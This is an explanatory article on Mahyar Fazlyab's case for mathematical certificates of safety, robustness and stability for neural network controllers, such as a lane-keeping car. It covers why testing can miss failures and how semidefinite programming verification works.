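# Mahyar Fazlyab's case for formal guarantees in safety-critical systems that use neural networks

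## What does Mahyar Fazlyab argue, and where does he say it?

Mahyar Fazlyab researches control theory and optimization at Johns Hopkins University. He works on neural networks that control physical machines, and on ways to prove mathematically that these networks do what their designers want. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to data, so nobody writes its behavior down as rules. Fazlyab argues that engineers need proofs about a network's behavior when its failure could injure people. He makes this case in the openings of technical papers, in two tutorials and in a talk abstract.

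He came to the subject from mechanical engineering, which he studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. At the University of Pennsylvania he earned a master's degree in statistics and, in 2018, a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering. His department gave him its dissertation award in 2019. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher to work on verifying the safety of control systems with learned components, according to the biographical note in his *Safe deep learning in the feedback loop* (2020). DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and the National Science Foundation funded some of that work. By December 2021 he had joined the electrical and computer engineering department at Johns Hopkins, and a May 2026 paper still lists the university as his affiliation.

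### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a car has to stay in the middle of its lane. Ten times a second, sensors estimate the car's distance from the center and its heading, and a controller turns those two numbers into a steering command. Engineers have long written such controllers as formulas, but a neural network can do the same job. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes a neural network controller whose input is the tracking error and whose output is the control command. The network may have learned by trial and error against a score, or by imitating a slower controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. Either way, the car is now a learning-enabled system, meaning that at least one of its components got its behavior from training on data. It is also safety-critical, because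 its failure can injure people or cause serious damage.

The command moves the car, the movement changes the measurements, and the new measurements go back into the network. This circle is a closed loop. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, a tutorial of 2021, write a simple version of it as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B f(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the car at step $t$ (its position and heading, say), $f$ is the network, $A$ describes how the car would move without steering, and $B$ describes how a steering command affects it. The network's output at one step helps determine its input at the next.

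An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. In a simplified model, the only state is the car's distance $d$ from the center of the lane, and each step adds the network's correction to it. If the network always outputs $-0.5d$, the distance halves at every step, and an error of one centimeter shrinks to a hundredth of a millimeter after one second. If it outputs $+0.1d$ instead, steering slightly the wrong way, the distance grows by a tenth at each step, and the same error reaches 117 centimeters after five seconds. A car 1.8 meters wide in a 3.5-meter lane crosses the line when it is 85 centimeters off center.

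The designers have to state what they want from the car as a specification, which says precisely what the network or the system must do for every input in a stated set. A specification for the whole loop might require that, from any start within 30 centimeters of the center and two degrees of straight ahead, the car stays within 85 centimeters of the center for the next ten seconds. In the tutorial's notation, $X_t$ is the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at step $t$ given all the permitted starts, and $A_t$ is the set of states to avoid. The specification requires that $X_t$ and $A_t$ have no point in common at any step up to the last. A narrower specification for the network alone might require that it steer right by no more than three degrees for every measured offset between 19 and 21 centimeters to the left. Both specifications cover infinitely many cases,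 while a test drive tries one at a time.

A certificate is a mathematical object or bound that proves a specification for every input in its set. For the well-behaved loop above, $V(d) = d^2$ is a certificate. Each step halves $d$, which cuts $V$ to a quarter of its value, so the car closes in on the center from any starting point and never gets farther away than it began. Control theorists call such a $V$ a Lyapunov function. It was easy to find because the network in the example is a straight line. A real network bends in many places, and finding certificates for it is the technical problem Fazlyab works on.

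He regularly asks for certificates of robustness, safety and stability, and the lane-keeping car shows how these differ. A robust network hardly changes its command when the measurements are slightly off. A safe car never enters a forbidden area, and a stable one returns to the center of the lane after a gust of wind. One of these properties does not guarantee the others. A stable car may cross the line on its way back to the center, and a robust network may steer toward the ditch regardless of small measurement errors. Fazlyab and colleagues call the right definition of robustness for neural networks an open question.

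### The argument

Assembled from the abstract and the tutorial, Fazlyab's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Neural networks can be highly sensitive to their inputs: a small change in what goes in can produce a large change in what comes out.
2. In a closed loop, a small perturbation can have a substantial effect on the system under control over time.
3. Networks are large and nonlinear, hence hard to analyze, and people mostly use them as black boxes without formal guarantees.
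4. Therefore the successful use of neural networks in safety-critical systems requires certificates of stability, robustness and safety.

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from images to show that neural networks are sensitive to small changes in their input. Changes too slight for a person to see cause good classifiers to mislabel ordinary photographs, and the changes need not be malicious, since compressing, resizing or cropping a picture can be enough. This evidence clearly applies to a lane-keeping network that takes the camera picture as its input. It is a weaker reason to distrust a network that takes only an offset and a heading, because such a network is quite different from an image classifier.

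Fazlyab says only that feedback can magnify errors. Controllers also use feedback to remove errors, as the halving loop does. The possibility of magnification is enough for his argument, because engineers who cannot analyze the network they trained do not know whether their loop will shrink a one-centimeter error or multiply it.

The numbered premises don't fully support the conclusion. They establish a danger and some ignorance about its size, but a reader could accept both and prescribe a longer test program, or a human driver ready to take the wheel, instead of proof. Fazlyab and his co-authors make two further claims elsewhere that narrow the gap. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues write in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) that unsafe control actions can have catastrophic consequences in robotics, aerospace and energy management. Fazlyab and colleagues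 wrote in 2019 that hardening a network against particular attacks scales well and works in practice, but still leaves some failures undetected. This second claim matters a great deal, because if testing could find nearly everything important, the premises would support more testing, and the case for requiring proof would be much weaker.

### From the 2020 talk to the 2026 paper

Fazlyab makes the case in four documents after 2019. He wrote only the first alone, an abstract for a University of Southern California talk scheduled over Zoom for March 23, 2020. Fazlyab (2020) had supplied the same abstract for a March 6 colloquium at Penn, which the organizers cancelled. He wrote the second, a 2021 tutorial for a conference on decision and control, with Manfred Morari and George Pappas of Penn. The third is a 2025 tutorial with eight co-authors, and the most recent is the introduction to *Hierarchical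 End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026).

The 2019 paper already states that safety-critical applications "require provable robustness". Its introduction has little to do with feedback, though, and its examples include speech recognition and voice commands as well as self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance. The 2020 abstract focuses on the feedback loop. The perturbations Fazlyab lists there are noisy measurements, uncertain initial conditions and disturbances, all common in control engineering. He still mentions adversarial attacks, but the danger he describes can now arise without an attacker.

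In the same abstract, Fazlyab calls it "of utmost importance" to develop tools that provide "useful certificates of stability, safety, and robustness". The abstract of the 2021 tutorial repeats this sentence almost word for word. Because Fazlyab first published it under his own name, and the tutorial draws on five papers he co-wrote, it seems fair to read this much of the joint text as his own view. The tutorial's introduction is stronger, stating that adoption in safety-critical systems "will require strict guarantees of stability, robustness, and safety". This makes guarantees a condition of success, whereas the talk abstract described certificates as important to develop. The condition also covers the whole loop, while the demand in the 2019 version was for robustness to changes in the input.

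By 2025 the concerns have broadened, and Drgoňa and colleagues say that learned models often lack guarantees of physical consistency and generalizability as well as safety. A physically inconsistent model of a car might, for instance, predict a turn that no tire could hold. The applications now also include medical decision-making and energy systems, and the range of remedies has grown. The 2021 tutorial was about analyzing a network that had already been trained, and it left training for robustness to future work. The later tutorial gives much of its space to building safety in from the start, for instance with a predictive safety filter. In a car, such a filter uses a model of the car to predict where the network's proposed command leads. It changes the command only if the prediction breaks a safety constraint, and then as little as possible.

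The 2025 tutorial is also looser about what counts as verification. It defines the field as methods that "formally or empirically certify" that a system stays within its safety constraints, and it includes simulation and random sampling alongside proof, while noting that sampling often gives up completeness for scale. This is a concession compared with the "strict guarantees" of 2021. It is hard to say whether Fazlyab made it himself or only put his name to it, because the tutorial has nine authors, several with methods of their own to present.

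In their 2026 introduction, Entesari and Fazlyab return to the subject of proof. They call reliability essential for deploying neural networks in safety-critical applications, such as autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and control. They seek an upper bound on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, which they tighten for smooth networks by tracking how quickly the network's curvature can change. They describe the certification that such bounds allow as "sound, though conservative", meaning that the proofs are valid but the method may fail to prove some things that are true. The 2021 tutorial made the same admission in its technical part, while the 2026 paper makes it in the opening paragraphs. Those paragraphs mention closed loops only as one setting in which the problem arises, and they omit the earlier warning about magnified perturbations. Entesari and Fazlyab also put less emphasis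 on the complaint that networks lack guarantees, and instead report substantial progress on methods that can compute such bounds in reasonable time.

In all these versions, Fazlyab treats certificates as the way to get neural networks into safety-critical systems. In the 2020 abstract, the weaknesses of neural networks are challenges that "limit their adoption", a complaint about lost opportunities as much as accidents. He never suggests keeping learned controllers out of cars or aircraft until the mathematics is complete.

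### Policy and general-purpose AI

Fazlyab argues that safety-critical systems require guarantees, but he does not discuss who should require them or what should happen to a system that has none. In the four documents, he does not propose a law, ask a regulator to demand certificates, or set a level of risk below which a system could do without one. He appears to have made no public statement on AI policy or on the risks of general-purpose AI, which usually means large language models and the agents built on them.

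The closest source is a joint paper by Johns Hopkins and Amazon researchers, for which Fazlyab is the corresponding author. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) study how to make a language model forget particular training data without retraining it from scratch. Their reasons touch briefly on policy: privacy, misinformation, harmful content, copyright and rules such as the "right to be forgotten". Earlier methods added a penalty for forgetting too little to a penalty for damaging the rest of the model, and had to balance the two. Entesari and colleagues take a control engineer's approach and maximize forgetting under a hard limit on the damage. A user can specify, for example, that the model's error on the data it should retain must not rise by more than a tenth.

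That limit applies to an average over a data set, whereas a certificate in Fazlyab's usual sense would cover every prompt in a stated set. The theorem behind the method assumes convex losses over an idealized class of models, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that it may not strictly hold for an actual network with finitely many parameters. Their evidence that the forgetting works is scores on two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, and another language model assigned some of those scores.

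## Why is testing a neural network not enough?

Fazlyab's case for proof depends on tests missing failures that matter. In their 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues show how this can happen by turning a specification into a maximization problem. They choose a function $J$ of the network's output that is positive when the output breaks the specification and zero or negative otherwise. The network $f$ satisfies the specification over a set of inputs $X$ if

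$$\sup_{x \in X} J(f(x)) \le 0,$$

where "sup" is, in effect, the largest value that $J$ reaches on the set. Take the lane-keeping network that must steer right by no more than three degrees at every measured offset between 19 and 21 centimeters. Here $J$ is the steering angle minus three, and verification means finding the worst offset in the range.

A tester can show that the network fails by finding one offset with $J$ above zero, but seeing only negative values doesn't show that it passes, because the tester still doesn't know the largest value of $J$ across all offsets.

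### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the deliberate search for an input that violates the specification. A common way to do it is projected gradient search, which starts at some permitted input, works out in which direction $J$ rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leads outside the permitted set, the search moves back to the nearest point inside:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_X\big(x + \eta \nabla J(x)\big),$$

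where $\eta$ sets the length of the step and $J$ is now a function of the input. The search ends at a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises $J$ any further. A network can have many of these, and nothing at one peak indicates whether a higher one exists elsewhere. A search that ends without a violation therefore gives no guarantee.

In an invented example, suppose the steering angle rises gently to 2.8 degrees in the middle of the range, except for a spike to 3.4 degrees whose base is a hundredth of a centimeter wide. A search with small steps climbs the spike only if it starts on that base, which has a 1 in 200 chance for a random start. The probability that a hundred random starts all miss it is $0.995^{100}$, or about 0.61.

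Researchers sometimes accept a search for counterexamples in place of a formal proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) counts "empirical" verification as successful when a strong gradient search finds no counterexample. It cites earlier work that validated controllers this way, but notes that the method gives no formal guarantee.

Random tests without any search have the same weakness. If one input in 10,000 violates the specification, the probability that 10,000 independent random tests all miss it is

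$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

It takes about 30,000 tests to bring that below 5 percent, and the tester doesn't know beforehand how rare the violation is.

### Small errors in a loop

Feedback makes testing harder. In the earlier loop whose one-centimeter error grew past a meter in 50 steps, the network's first mistake is only a millimeter, which a test of single outputs would be unlikely to catch. After 20 steps the error is still below seven centimeters, so a two-second test drive would pass. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) cites ten papers with examples of learned controllers that performed substantially worse under small uncertainties absent from training.

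The decisive mistake can also come long before the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to stop. Tests therefore have to cover whole drives. If the errors in measured offset and heading can differ at every step, a ten-second drive depends on 200 separate errors as well as the starting point, and random tests try few of the possible combinations.

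### Networks that passed their tests

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained networks to drive behind another car on a simulated highway. At each step the network chose to brake, coast or accelerate. Before checking any network, they used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of software that controls moving machines, to prove a theorem. The cars will never collide, however long the trip, if the network never chooses an action that takes its car from a state where braking would avert a collision to one where it wouldn't. Proving that a network is safe on a trip of any length therefore only requires checking its individual decisions in every state, and a verifier can search for all the states where it chooses wrongly.

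Prebet and colleagues' first network drove flawlessly in the simulator's default traffic but failed verification. They attributed the failure partly to the simulator, in which the car ahead rarely braked hard. They then trained a second, smaller network in traffic where a car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. This network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash.

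The verifier ran for 1.9 hours on this second network and returned 11,059 regions of states in which the network's choice broke the rule. The researchers then started the simulator from representative states in those regions and recorded 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

A few of these crashes happened only because the simulator computed the cars' motion in steps that were too coarse. In 181 of the default cases and 40 of the braking cases, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which the theorem rules out. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. The 1,000 clean runs were valid, but they sampled a limited range of situations, while the specification covered every permitted combination of positions and speeds, with two to five cars on the road.

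A better-aimed test program might have found those crashes. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to plant errors that even a strong search would miss. They used synthetic data with 10 to 75 numbers per input, and trained 26 small networks to classify correctly everywhere around each example except at one chosen point. They then looked for each of the 260 planted points with a gradient search, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack. The searches missed 206 of the points. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, while the search had to cover a range of 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

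These networks learned to hide their mistakes, so the experiment shows that such violations can exist and leaves open how often they arise in ordinary training. Verifiers with a time limit of 100 seconds rarely found the planted points either. But a verifier that works correctly gives no verdict in that situation, whereas a tester whose search comes up empty may well record a pass. (Bugs led three of the verifiers to certify some of the faulty networks, and the purpose of the benchmark was to expose such bugs.)

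### How much a clean record proves

The best argument for relying on testing is that nobody needs certainty about every input, and enough random tests do put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each test, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For the second highway network, 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 percent.

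The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how it works, so it applies to systems that are far too large for a proof. It can also justify using a controller in a larger region than a proof would allow. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. The region in which they could verify safety statistically was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified region for the cart and pole, and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor.

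The $3/n$ rule assumes, however, that the tests come from the same conditions as later use. The first highway network passed every test in default traffic, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead made emergency stops and the car it controlled had the weakest brakes the specification allowed. Conditions can also change after testing, as tires wear or traffic shifts, and retraining the network resets the count of clean tests to zero.

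The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and there is no adversary. If low sun on a westbound road makes a network misread a camera image, every car with that network may fail there on the same evening. A failure rate of one in a billion offers little protection against an attacker who knows which input causes a failure, because the attacker can choose that input instead of drawing one at random.

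Even when the assumptions hold, the number of tests needed can be impractical. Suppose each test is a ten-second stretch of driving. Ten thousand clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of three in 10,000. At that rate, a car driven for an hour a day, or 360 stretches, would leave its lane about every nine days. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million would take 300 million clean tests, or about 95 years of continuous driving. Simulation can shorten that time if the simulator matches the road.

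A low failure rate is good enough when failures do little harm or something else catches them. A warehouse robot that stops for no reason once in a thousand trips is a nuisance. For a large fleet of cars in which a wrong command can kill, the acceptable rate is so low that road tests alone can hardly demonstrate it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026), a tutorial Fazlyab did not work on, states that safety-critical use requires "guarantees that cannot be obtained through empirical testing alone". This is true of a specification that covers every input in a continuous range, but too strong for a failure rate, which tests can bound if their assumptions hold.

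### Probability in Fazlyab's own work

Fazlyab has worked on probabilistic guarantees too. Sensor noise often has no hard limit, and if it follows a bell curve, any reading is possible, however unlikely. A specification over all possible readings may then be impossible to meet. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, instead prove a lower bound on the chance of a safe output. They take a confidence region $\mathcal{E}_p$, which contains the random input $X$ with probability at least $p$, and certify that the network sends every point of that region into the safe set $S$. The output is then safe whenever the input falls in the region, so

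$$\Pr(f(X) \in S) \ge \Pr(X \in \mathcal{E}_p) \ge p.$$

This still requires a worst-case proof, but only over the confidence region.

Suppose the lane-keeping car is 20 centimeters off center and its sensor error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a centimeter. About 95 percent of readings then fall within two standard deviations, between 19 and 21 centimeters. A certificate for that range proves that the network stays within the three-degree limit with probability at least 0.95. If the engineer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the paper's version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees a probability of at least 0.75.

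At ten readings a second, 95 percent still allows a violation every two seconds on average. Certifying five standard deviations each way would leave out about one reading in 1.7 million if the errors follow a bell curve, but without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it would leave out at most one in 25. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on what the engineer knows about rare, large errors. Unlike the $3/n$ rule, the result needs no sample and has no confidence level. It also holds against an adversary who can choose any input inside the certified region.

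In a small experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues took networks with two inputs, random weights and one layer of 10 to 50 neurons. They computed a region guaranteed to contain 95 percent of the outputs and plotted 10,000 sampled outputs against it. They left closed-loop systems to future work. More recently, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed both a guaranteed lower and a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a safe output.

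The 2025 tutorial by Drgoňa, Fazlyab and colleagues goes further toward testing. It describes methods that run many sampled inputs through a system, draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each result, and use the union of the balls to estimate everything the system can reach. These methods work even when parts of the system are unknown. With enough samples and a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the output can change, the estimate is accurate to within $\epsilon$ with high probability. Drgoňa and colleagues caution that it is generally difficult to guarantee, even with high probability, that a closed loop that starts in an estimated set will never leave it.

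Tests can bound a network's output across a whole range of inputs if the engineer also knows a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose the steering angle in the earlier example changes by at most one degree per centimeter of offset. Then 21 tests, one every millimeter from 19 to 21 centimeters, are enough. Every offset in the range is within half a millimeter of a tested one, so if the highest tested angle is 2.8 degrees, the true maximum is at most 2.85. Without that limit, the same 21 tests cannot rule out the spike to 3.4 degrees, and finding the limit requires analyzing the network.

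## What would count as a guarantee, and how is one computed?

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the worst case. In the steering example, this is a value that the steering angle cannot exceed for any offset in the range. A bound of 2.9 degrees proves that the network meets its three-degree limit, but a bound of 3.2 is inconclusive because the true maximum could be above or below three.

An exact method computes the maximum itself. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed activation function to it. The common ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so every ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear and its maximum is easy to find. But fifty neurons that could each be on or off allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Exact solvers skip most of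 these, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore settle for incomplete verification, which computes an upper bound that may lie above the true maximum.

### Turning neurons into inequalities

A ReLU neuron with input $x$ and output $y = \max(0, x)$ has a kink at zero, which makes it awkward to optimize over. Its input and output nevertheless satisfy some simple quadratic relations. Suppose a quick preliminary calculation has shown that $x$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Then

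$$y(y-x)=0,\qquad y\,(y-c)\le 0,\qquad (y-x)(y-c)\le 0,$$

where $c = u(x-l)/(u-l)$ is the height at $x$ of the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The equation leaves only two possibilities, $y=0$ and $y=x$. The inequality $y(y-c)\le 0$ excludes $y=x$ when $x$ is negative, and $(y-x)(y-c)\le 0$ excludes $y=0$ when $x$ is positive. Together, the three relations describe the ReLU exactly over its range.

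Relations of this kind are quadratic constraints, which control engineers have long used for parts of a machine that they cannot model exactly. These constraints describe smooth activation functions only approximately. For example, when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, the S-shaped curve $y=\tanh(x)$ lies between the lines $y=0.76x$ and $y=x$. Every point on the curve therefore satisfies $(y-0.76x)(y-x)\le 0$, but so does every other point between those lines.

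Further constraints can link pairs of neurons. Because a ReLU never rises faster than its input, the outputs of any two neurons differ by no more than their inputs do. In their 2019 verification paper, Fazlyab and colleagues found that linking neurons in different layers tightened the bounds, but they saw no benefit from links within a layer.

### Adding the inequalities up

The next step, which control theorists call the S-procedure, derives the specification from the constraints. It multiplies each known inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results. The specification holds if the expression it requires to be non-negative is always at least as large as this sum.

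Take a single ReLU neuron with an input between $-1$ and $1$, and suppose the specification says that its output never exceeds 1. This is obvious, which makes the method easy to check. The range of the input gives $1-x^2\ge 0$, and the ReLU gives $y(x-y)=0$. With multipliers of ½ and 1,

$$1-y=\tfrac12(1-x^2)+y(x-y)+\tfrac12(1-y)^2+\tfrac12(x-y)^2.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation. The first term on that side cannot be negative, the second is zero, and the other two are squares, so $1-y$ is never negative and $y$ never exceeds 1. The multipliers are the certificate. Finding them takes some work, but anyone can check them with school algebra.

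In a whole network, a computer has to find the multipliers. It writes each quadratic expression as a symmetric matrix, with a row for every input and every neuron and one more for the constants. A quadratic expression is never negative, whatever numbers go into it, exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. (The two squares in the example correspond to a matrix with eigenvalues 0, 0.5 and 1.5.) The condition to satisfy is

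$$M_{\text{in}}(P)+\sum_k M_{\text{mid}}(Q^k)\preceq M_{\text{out}}(Q^f),$$

where $M_{\text{in}}$ describes the permitted inputs, the $M_{\text{mid}}$ terms describe the layers of neurons with their weights, and $M_{\text{out}}$ describes the specification. The sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The unknown multipliers sit inside $P$ and the $Q^k$, and each enters only in proportion, never squared or multiplied by another. This makes the condition a linear matrix inequality.

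The solutions of such an inequality form a convex set, so a search among them can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall, as a gradient search for violations can. The computer can also find the best provable bound by replacing the 1 in $1-y$ with an unknown $d$ and searching for the smallest $d$ for which a proof still exists. This problem is a semidefinite program, or SDP, which standard solvers can handle.

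### Why the proof holds for the real network

Suppose the solver has found suitable multipliers. For any permitted input to the real network, the values that the neurons receive and produce satisfy all the constraints, because the constraints hold for every input-output pair of each neuron. The expressions on the left of the matrix inequality are therefore non-negative. The expression on the right, which represents the specification, is at least as large as their sum, so it is also non-negative and the specification holds.

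The argument uses only the constraints, so it also covers combinations of numbers that the network cannot produce. In the one-neuron example, $x=0.5$ and $y=0$ satisfy both relations in the proof, although a real ReLU would output 0.5. Fazlyab and colleagues describe this as replacing the network with an abstraction of it. The abstraction's set of outputs is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output of the real network and possibly others. The additional outputs can raise the computed maximum but never lower it, so the engineer may fail to prove a bound that holds but cannot prove a false one.

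### Robustness: how far an input can move

The 21 steering tests required a limit on how fast the network's output can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. An SDP can bound $L$ too, if its constraints describe how two runs of the same network differ. Fazlyab and colleagues first did this in 2019 with LipSDP.

Suppose a network in the car looks at a camera image and gives the label "clear road" a score of 3 and the label "obstacle" a score of 1. The label changes only if the scores meet. The shortest way there is for one score to fall by 1 and the other to rise by 1, which moves the pair of scores a distance of

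$$\delta=\frac{|3-1|}{\sqrt2}\approx 1.41.$$

If the Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most 10, a change in the image of size $\epsilon$ moves the scores by at most $10\epsilon$, so a change smaller than $\delta/L = 0.14$ cannot alter the label. With more than two labels, the label with the second-highest score determines $\delta$.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a radius of 0.14 allows one pixel to change by 0.14, or 10,000 pixels to change by 0.0014 each. If the solver can prove only that $L$ is at most 20, the certified radius falls to 0.07, which is still correct but covers a smaller range of changes.

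The Lipschitz constant describes the network's sensitivity in every direction, while a particular label may depend on only a few of them. An engineer can instead fix the set of permitted changes and use an SDP to try to prove directly that the right label keeps the highest score. This takes one SDP for each incorrect label, so a network with ten labels needs nine for every image.

### Stability: a loop that always shrinks its error

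In the first lane-keeping example, the squared distance $d^2$ was a Lyapunov function for a network that was simply a straight line. The same function can work for a network with many bends, if the engineer can prove limits on its output. Consider the loop

$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+f(x_t),$$

in which the network $f$ outputs zero at $x=0$, and $f(x)/x$ provably lies between $-0.3$ and $0.2$ everywhere else. Each step then multiplies the state by a number between 0.2 and 0.7. Its size falls to at most 0.7 of what it was, so $V(x)=x^2$ falls to at most 0.49 of its value. The state approaches zero from any starting point, whatever $f$ does between its limits.

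The S-procedure gives the same result. The limits on $f$ amount to the quadratic constraint $(f+0.3x)(0.2x-f)\ge 0$, and a multiplier of 2.8 completes the proof:

$$0.49x^2-(0.5x+f)^2=2.8\,(f+0.3x)(0.2x-f)+1.8\,(f-0.2x)^2.$$

If the claim is true, the S-procedure always finds a proof when there is a single constraint, as here, but it may miss one when there are several. The limits can also be too loose. If the solver could prove only that $f(x)/x$ is at most 0.6, that bound would allow the state to grow by a tenth at each step, so the loop could not be certified even though it was still stable.

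A car has several state variables, and its offset may grow for a moment while its heading improves. A suitable Lyapunov function therefore has to combine them, as $V(x)=(x-x_\star)^\top P(x-x_\star)$ does, where $x_\star$ is the resting point and the matrix $P$ holds the weights. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab require $V$ to fall by a fixed factor at each step and write this as a quadratic constraint on the network. The solver can then search for $P$ and the multipliers together.

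The limits on a network often hold only in some region. Suppose those in the scalar loop hold only for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. A state that starts there moves closer to zero, so it stays in the region and the limits still apply at the next step. The interval is therefore a positively invariant set, meaning that a state that starts inside it never leaves. In the tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues call such a set an "ultimate safety certification" because its guarantee has no time limit. Stability alone does not prevent a car from crossing the line on its way back to the center, but a car that starts in an invariant set wholly within the lane will stay in the lane.

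A semidefinite program restricted to states near zero can have a solution even when the loop is unstable, so a solution does not by itself certify local stability. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), which uses polynomials of higher degree, gives the example of a loop that doubles its state at every step, where the program can have a solution when restricted to states within one half of zero.

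Other researchers were working on stability proofs at the same time. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) combined Lyapunov functions with local limits on each neuron. Their SDP finds an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system is guaranteed to return to rest. They applied it to an inverted pendulum and to a network that steers a car, and their proofs can allow for time delays and some errors in the model of the machine. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) covers a special class of continuous-time feedback loops in which checking the two extremes of the network's limits is enough, much as in the scalar example.

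### Reachability: where the state can be at each step

Many specifications cover a limited time, such as ten seconds of driving, so a proof can follow the set of possible states forward step by step. In the scalar loop, a state that starts within 1 of zero is within 0.7 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.343 after three. If the state starts within 0.8 of zero and the forbidden region begins at 0.85, the state never enters that region.

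These intervals over-approximate the reachable sets. If the network outputs zero everywhere, the state is within 0.125 after three steps, and the computed interval is nearly three times too wide. The excess builds up because each step starts from the previous step's widened set. Drgoňa and colleagues call this buildup the wrapping effect.

The result also depends on analyzing the network and the machine together. For states within 1 of zero, the network's output stays between -0.3 and 0.3. An analysis that used only this range would have to assume the worst output at every state, giving bounds of 0.8 after one step and 0.512 after three. The proof of 0.343 also uses the relationship between each state and the network's output there.

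When a system has several state variables, Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the reachable set in a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The engineer chooses the directions of the faces, then solves one SDP per face to find the tightest bound the method can prove in that direction. The polytope becomes the set of starting states for the next step. The specification holds if no polytope touches a forbidden region and, when the system must also reach a goal, the last polytope lies inside the goal region.

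### The first demonstrations

Fazlyab and colleagues tested their 2019 method, DeepSDP, on a personal computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. They generated ReLU networks with random weights, ten inputs and one output, and bounded the largest output when each input could move by 0.2 either way. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each number of hidden layers (the layers of neurons between input and output). Times in seconds are in parentheses. Linear programming took negligible time.

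| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP method | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (25.96) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.74 (4.71) | 7.62 |
| 3 | not reported | 11.08 (34.18) | 12.21 (31.20) | 50.60 |
| 4 | not reported | 47.74 (78.95) | 54.15 (94.74) | 368.65 |
| 5 | not reported | 218.8 (164.63) | 266.3 (207.77) | 3,004.9 |

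DeepSDP's average bound was about 5 percent above the true maximum with one hidden layer and 24 percent above it with two. Its bounds were the tightest of the three incomplete methods throughout, and with five layers the linear bound was almost 14 times DeepSDP's. The exact values are missing for the deeper networks, so we can't tell how close DeepSDP came to the true maximum there. The networks were also untrained, so the results are useful for comparing the methods but are little evidence about the networks engineers would use.

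A second experiment used a neural network to control a system in a feedback loop. The system had two state variables and was unstable without control. Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to imitate a slower, optimizing controller at 6,284 sampled states. They then looked for the largest square around the resting point that the system could not leave. To test a square, they enclosed every state the system could reach from it in one step and checked that this enclosure lay inside the square. The square they found allowed each variable to vary by 0.65 in either direction. The specification permitted values up to 5, but no controller could have kept the system within that limit from every permitted starting state, because once the second variable passes 2.5, the strongest permitted command can't stop it from growing.

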